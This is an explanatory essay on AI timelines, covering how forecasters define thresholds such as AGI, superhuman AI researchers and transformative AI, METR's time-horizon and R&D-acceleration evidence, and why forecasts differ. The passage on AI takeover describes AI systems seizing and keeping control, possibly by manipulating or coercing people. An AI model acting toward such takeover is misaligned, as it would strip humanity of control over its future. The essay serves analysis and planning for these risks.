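# How soon AI could threaten civilization, and how to allocate resources without knowing

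## What an AI timeline is, and what would count as a threat to civilization

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of capability. Governments, charities and AI companies care about these estimates because some researchers expect AI systems that could do civilization-scale damage, for instance by escaping human control or giving a few people unmatched power. Some think these systems could arrive in 2027, others decades later. AI already harms people through fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, and experts and money committed to reducing these harms are not available for preventing a future catastrophe, or vice versa. How to divide the effort depends only partly on when the more dangerous systems might arrive.

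### A distribution, not a date

In conversation, an AI timeline is usually a single year. Strictly, it is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date and usually some to "never", adding up to 100%. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds the following view about some threshold (the numbers are invented).

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
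|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 9% | 13% |
| 2029 | 11% | 24% |
| 2030 | 9% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 40% |
| 2032 | 6% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 3% a year | 72% |
| 2041–2050 | 1% a year | 82% |
| 2051–2070 | 0.5% a year | 92% |
| After 2070, or never | 8% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The forecaster gives only a 24% chance of arrival by the end of that year, so it will probably pass without the event. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2033. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2028 to 2066. The median is later than the mode, and the interval extends much further after the median than before it, because the distribution has a long right tail, meaning small yearly probabilities that continue for decades. In a symmetrical distribution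 with one peak, the mode and the median would be the same. The tail affects the mean even more. The mean would be about 2042 if the last 8% all fell in 2100, and about 2074 if it fell in 2500. If any of that 8% stands for "never", there is no mean.

Real forecasts have this shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines one by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since revised it. The forecast peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord observes that if it were summed up as "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five". People can also seem to disagree when they are describing different parts of the same curve. On the invented numbers above, "there is a one-in-three chance by the end of 2030" and "it will probably take longer than that" are both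 correct.

A planner needs the whole curve because the stakes differ across it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that when growth is exponential or faster, the margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use to a decision-maker. The usual tool for such decisions is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A precaution that would save 1,000 lives in a scenario with a 10% probability, and none otherwise, has an expected value of 100 lives, even though it will most likely save nobody.

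Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Someone who expects governments to intervene could accept every technical claim in that forecast and still predict a later date.

### The thresholds people forecast

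Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known threshold and the loosest. It means, roughly, AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, but people set the bar at different heights. Benjamin Todd compares the main definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind defined "competent AGI" as matching the 50th percentile of skilled humans over a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Yoshua Bengio and co-authors list ten cognitive abilities and score a model against the human level on each. Even researchers who share a definition may state it differently. Genewein and colleagues adopt DeepMind's "competent" level but describe it as that of the median human, which, read literally, is a lower bar than the median skilled human.

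The term is loose enough that some people think AI has already passed the threshold. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not establish generality. Both sides were looking at the same systems, so better forecasting could not have settled their disagreement.

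The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines milestones by what an AI could replace. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, so a company would rather rely on such systems alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. A SAR must fully automate coding and match the company's top researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

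The AI Futures Project defines a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as one that matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The group's working test is whether the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

Superintelligence is a higher bar, and its definitions also vary. The AI Futures Project compares the system with individuals, and defines the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use a comparison the size of a research field. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

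Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects on the world. Ord uses the term for AI capable enough to bring civilizational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with human ones), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

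AI need not reach these thresholds in a fixed order. Todd points out that an AI that excelled at scientific research but failed at most other jobs could transform society without being general. An AI could also be general without yet transforming society. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who might need anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to reach senior-level competence. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is also uncertain. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), gives a 25% chance that less than two years will separate AGI from an AI able to advance technology by a century in one year, and a 25% chance that the gap will be 50 years or more.

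Ord argues that such vague terms can still be useful for planning. He imagines hikers about to climb a mountain that rises through the clouds. As they climb, a faint haze appears and thickens until they can see only a few metres, and much later it thins again. No single step takes them into or out of the cloud, but expecting to pass through it still gave them reason, before they set out, to bring a rope for the poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. In this analogy, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord thinks we are already entering the haze.

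Vague definitions matter more when the threshold is close. A dispute about two years either way hardly matters if the threshold is 20 years away, but it is as large as the forecast itself if the threshold is two years away. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes this point in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026): for someone whose timelines are a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. Cotra defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. Cotra concedes that the 25% is arbitrary, and a different figure would give a different date.

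### When AI could threaten civilization

The ability to threaten civilization is a further threshold. Ord's definition of transformative AI includes the power to take over the world as one of several examples, which could come true years apart.

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader concept, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This requires both capabilities sufficient to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. Most timelines cover only the capabilities, so someone can forecast AI that could take over in 2030 without forecasting a catastrophe that year, and two people with identical timelines can hold very different views of the danger.

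Takeover might become possible before AI can do everything humans do. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and keep control while still needing people for key physical tasks, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. An AI system that caused human extinction would need greater capabilities to survive, because AIs and robots would then have to run the power plants, mine the quartz and make the chips. Cotra calls a population of AIs that could do all this "self-sufficient".

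Even people who agree on the definition of that milestone disagree about when it will be reached. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years, mainly because he thinks cheap, durable and dexterous robots are a long way off. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone and expects weaker ones, such as those based on how many human workers an AI population would still need, to matter more for policy.

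Cotra also defines three stages in between. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when machines alone can just barely produce any output, "parity" when removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output. Cotra expects that by the time AI has supremacy over its own production, from mines to chip factories, every country will depend on an automated military, and takeover would be trivial for AI systems that sought it. The danger would be plain by then, but nobody knows at which stage it begins.

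Some routes to disaster don't require a hostile AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes a takeover by AGI from a catastrophe in which the AGI obeys people and some of them use it to subjugate the rest. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts people passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining it. In such cases, when disaster might occur depends on what people hand over and to whom, as well as on what the technology can do.

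We cannot determine from present tests how far off any of this is. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, today's systems use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, but this is evidence about component capabilities and does not show that the systems could cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that scored the available studies for validity, rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak. It attributed the rating to the immaturity of the tests, so the rating does not show that the risk is low.

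### Two disputes that people often run together

People who agree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still disagree about whether to prioritize a possible future catastrophe or the harms AI already causes.

| | Dangerous AI arrives soon | Dangerous AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| **Future catastrophe first** | Slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI now, and seek an international agreement while there is still time. | Found research fields, train specialists and build institutions now, because they take decades to mature. |
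| **Present harms first** | Little that anyone does in the few years left would change the outcome, whereas enforcing the law against fraud and discrimination helps people now. | Nobody can prepare sensibly for technology so remote. Bias, surveillance and poor working conditions need the attention. |

Lifland and colleagues hold the first of these positions. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone can also consistently expect powerful AI early and put present harms first, if they think that preparation can achieve little or that powerful AI will probably turn out safe. So a person who changes their mind about the date does not necessarily change rows. The rows are also less separate than the table suggests, because *Misalignment or misuse?* cites research on how current and near-term AI may itself add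 to existential risk.

The resources to allocate are money, skilled labour, political attention and regulatory capacity. Money is the easiest to save or redirect. Skilled labour takes longer to build up, because a researcher who understands both machine learning and computer security needs years of training. Political attention is scarce because a legislature passes only so many laws in a session and a minister's interest fades. Regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, legal powers and technical knowledge of public agencies, also takes a long time to build. But an official who has learned to audit a hiring algorithm has learned something about auditing other AI systems, so this resource may serve both rows of the table.

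### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

What counts as a "short" or "long" timeline has changed over the years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the shift in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin at once because preparing could take that long. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and wanted to work on bias, surveillance and labour conditions instead. People with short timelines bore the burden of proof. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

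As Ord restates the point, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, so a forecast of fifteen years, which counted as short in 2019, counts as long today. The shift is not universal. A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it described technology circles, and reported that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them. Lee's median of 50 years is long even in the old sense, but it is for self-sufficiency, a demanding threshold.

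## Current forecasts and the reasons they differ

Several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, and the AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues reported that everyone in the group now thought one would probably arrive during 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic.

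### Who expects what

Others drew milder conclusions from the same assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that forecasters were changing their minds too quickly, but gave no date.

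Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and is calling for a pause. This is the earliest date in the table below, but it is an estimate of when a takeover might become possible rather than a median forecast.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel moved the date to 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil argued that it would take longer. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI ever faster,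 would happen before 2029.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company already has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Surveys of the wider field give much later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents answered in late 2023, before any of the evidence in this section existed.

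| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A potential AI takeover | Within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35 to 65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close to it exists by the end of 2028 |
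| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
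| Ord | Transformative AI | A broad distribution, with no single favoured date |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Every occupation could be fully automated | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

The last two rows show how much the wording of a question can matter. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the researchers put the milestone for occupations 69 years after the one for tasks. The survey is poor evidence for any particular year, though it is good evidence that AI researchers did not share a firm view in 2023.

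The argument for an early date has four steps:

1. AI capabilities keep improving at something like the recent rate.
2. AI already speeds up AI research, and will speed it up further as it improves.
3. Automated research soon leads to AI that is better than people at almost everything.
4. Such AI quickly gains power in the world outside the laboratory.

A person can find each of the four steps likely and still doubt the conclusion. If they give each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 41%. A failed step may also delay the outcome rather than prevent it. For example, if AI did nothing to speed up research, ordinary progress could still produce dangerous systems, but more slowly.

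### Whether benchmark trends reflect real work

The most widely cited evidence for the first step is METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

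1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, the agent reaches 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon by how long tasks take people. A two-hour horizon is often misread as meaning that the AI works alone for two hours, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It is also often misread as meaning that the AI can do any job that takes a person two hours, but the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times know little about the project beforehand, much like a new employee or a freelancer.

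Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding longer tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

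In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time matters more for forecasting, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling time.

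Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption held fairly well outside that range, so the result casts more doubt on the growth recorded while models' time horizons were within it than on the growth since.

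The more serious objection is that the benchmark tasks differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model in September, these ratios imply that agents were 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI, or 9 minutes at Google, compared with nearly 27 hours on the benchmark estimate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

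The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure. Part of the difference comes from whose working times are used, since an OpenAI researcher who already knows the project might need two hours for something that would take METR's freelancers a day. The rest is probably because real research tasks have vague instructions and no automatic test for success.

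Capabilities are improving quickly, but the 27-hour figure exaggerates how much ordinary research an AI can do unaided. How much this delays the later milestones depends on how fast performance on real work is growing. If it started lower but is growing just as fast, a tenfold gap amounts to a delay of about a year. Naam's data suggest slower growth, but they cover only a few months.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

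Little direct evidence supported the second step until METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

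The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

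METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure, and it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

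Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz believes that the redactions conceal a stronger case than the public one. He may be right, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

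If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning, using a simple model:

- **From overall progress to better algorithms.** Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms must improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. If both had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, the figure would be 2.5. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
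- **From better algorithms to faster researchers.** Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. With experimental compute on its usual trend, discovering things three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes a range of 4 to 9.
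- **Allowing for harder problems.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now make them about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which seemed to fit. Cotra pictures each of them experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

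Tadepalli at first accepted this account but later doubted two parts of it. First, METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, so Anthropic's experimental compute has probably grown faster than usual. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling it would cut the extra labour needed from nine times to 4.5 times. In a more detailed model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute multiplies the overall rate of progress by 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

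Tadepalli also doubted the self-reports, which came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack. Staff chose an emoji to show how much faster the latest model made them. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. The 98% figure follows if research progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, since one researcher working seven times as fast would then be worth 49 working at normal speed. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

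OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question for the second of two posts called *Research acceleration*, published in November. It asked what they would give up to use its latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. On the same assumptions as before, that corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12%.

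This comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may be benefiting less than Anthropic. But even if GPT-5.2 had already doubled researchers' speed, the total speedup would be 2.6 times, far below the ten times that Cotra's argument requires. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. DeepMind's catching up would be surprising if AI assistance were already the main factor in which company leads, unless it had much better unreleased models than anyone supposed.

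Anthropic has its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, roughly a doubling of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. Anthropic agreed on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but in an amended filing to investors it attributed this to its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models. Earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so a warning may have been missed.

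METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, before its release. In September the evaluators found it substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development. The evidence supports a real speed-up from AI, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, and the forecasts for 2027 are sensitive to it.

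### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues first used METR's findings to estimate how much AI has sped up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That puts the real world five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*. They then used six methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive.

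| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much each extra point on the ECI speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
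| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Several of these methods leave out the further acceleration that better AI would bring, so their dates may be too late. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share much of their data. Most use Anthropic's figures, and at least two use staff self-reports. If the self-reports are inflated, the estimates that use them will err in the same direction.

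The last method also depends heavily on the figure of 1.7. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about the inputs, and this method keeps only the simulations that match that figure. They are a small and unusual minority. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations than in the typical one that matched only November's figure.

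If METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, is right instead, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, which is much closer to what the model predicted. Lifland and colleagues say they do not yet know why their model was wrong, and they regard their analysis of the possible reasons as highly preliminary.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar date with a simpler method. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast uses the same kind of data as the third method in the table, so it adds little independent support.

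### Whether automated research leads to superhuman ability everywhere

The third step assumes that a SAR, which would be superhuman at one occupation, would soon produce AI that is superhuman at nearly all of them. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. In the AI Futures Model, the move from a SAR to a TED-AI is also a further stage of the same research.

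Tadepalli replies that people with longer timelines dispute this. They think progress will depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. A SAR could design a better way to learn medicine, for example, but might still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. METR measured only how much AI is speeding up AI research, so its results should not change the mind of someone who accepts that AI research will be automated but doubts that the rest will follow. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it.

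Some evidence suggests a bottleneck in how AI companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

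Performance on these tasks is improving. A year ago METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar", whereas newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Calculating a doubling time requires a scale, and nobody has a good scale for measuring the quality of a research idea.

The weakness may matter even before the third step. The AI Futures Project's definition requires a SAR to match the best human researcher in research taste, much of which is judgment that is difficult to score. If AI struggles to learn this judgment, the SAR will arrive later. Learning it would weaken the objection to the third step, since judgment in AI research probably has something in common with judgment elsewhere, but AI would still need data from the physical world.

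The same objection applies to Patel's change of mind. Mathematics is among the fields where computers can check answers most completely, so rapid progress there is weak evidence about fields where they cannot. Patel does allow for some delay, and expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years but the best experts in every field only by 2030.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that automated research will run short of compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and more researchers are of limited use without it, so Erdil doubted that software improvements alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Cotra's calculation also includes this constraint, but treats labour as a partial substitute for compute. The less labour can replace compute, the sooner extra AI researchers stop helping. Since METR's analysis of bottlenecks at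 Anthropic is redacted, the public evidence does not settle how close that point is.

### Whether ability soon becomes power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against the fourth step. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last of these, diffusion, is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Hospitals, banks and governments also have good reasons to test a new system carefully before trusting it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

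They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can be very capable and have little influence if people do not give it access to money, machinery or authority. On this view, people will have time to notice problems and respond as AI spreads through society.

Kapoor's latest public comments are more about AI's abilities than its diffusion. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests, was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. These comments support the objection to the third step, but it is unclear from them whether METR's findings have changed Kapoor's view of how fast AI will spread.

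Slow diffusion is a strong reason to doubt that AI will automate most jobs within a year or two of becoming able to do them, but a weaker reason to expect safety. AI companies can immediately use new systems to help build their successors, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. OpenAI reports that its researchers already use coding agents throughout the day. A takeover might not require wide adoption either, if AI systems could seize control by manipulating or coercing people, as Cotra thinks possible.

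In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in writing that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The two camps still disagree, largely about whether such a system is coming soon.

### Which step each forecaster doubts

Kokotajlo and the rest of the AI Futures Project accept the first two steps and think the third has a substantial chance of happening by the end of 2027. Christiano appears to accept all four on an even shorter schedule. Mowshowitz does not dispute any of the steps but is less certain about the speed, because small changes in an exponential trend can change the date a lot.

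Naam rejects the usual evidence for the first step, arguing that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in practice. Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up research but thinks others overestimate the speedup, and doubts that METR's findings are evidence about the third step. Patel now accepts the first three steps on a timescale of several years. Erdil mainly doubts that automated research would lead to an explosion, though he still gives it a 20% chance before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the fourth step most. Ord's position does not require rejecting any step, because his broad distribution allows for each to succeed or fail.

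These differences are large, but they do not necessarily lead to different advice. Kokotajlo thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about one in five, but both favour preparing for one.

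## How confident anyone can be about the date

Forecasters who know one another's arguments well still disagree about AI timelines by a decade or more. In an essay for Forethought in early 2026, Ord argued that this disagreement is a reason for everyone, including the forecasters, to be less sure of the date.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord begins with the disagreement among intelligent, well-informed people from different fields, who bring evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can judge. When two equally capable forecasters disagree, each can expect to be the one who sees less clearly about half the time, so a forecaster who gives almost no weight to the other's dates is claiming an advantage without good reason. Since neither the forecasters nor an onlooker can tell who is right, Ord concludes that everybody should spread their probability across the full range of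 dates that informed people take seriously.

Expert forecasts were wide when Ord wrote. Even Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect powerful AI early, had an 80% interval for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) that ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. Every one of the leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

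A broad distribution does not entitle anyone to pick the date that suits them. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

### Averaging an early and a late forecast

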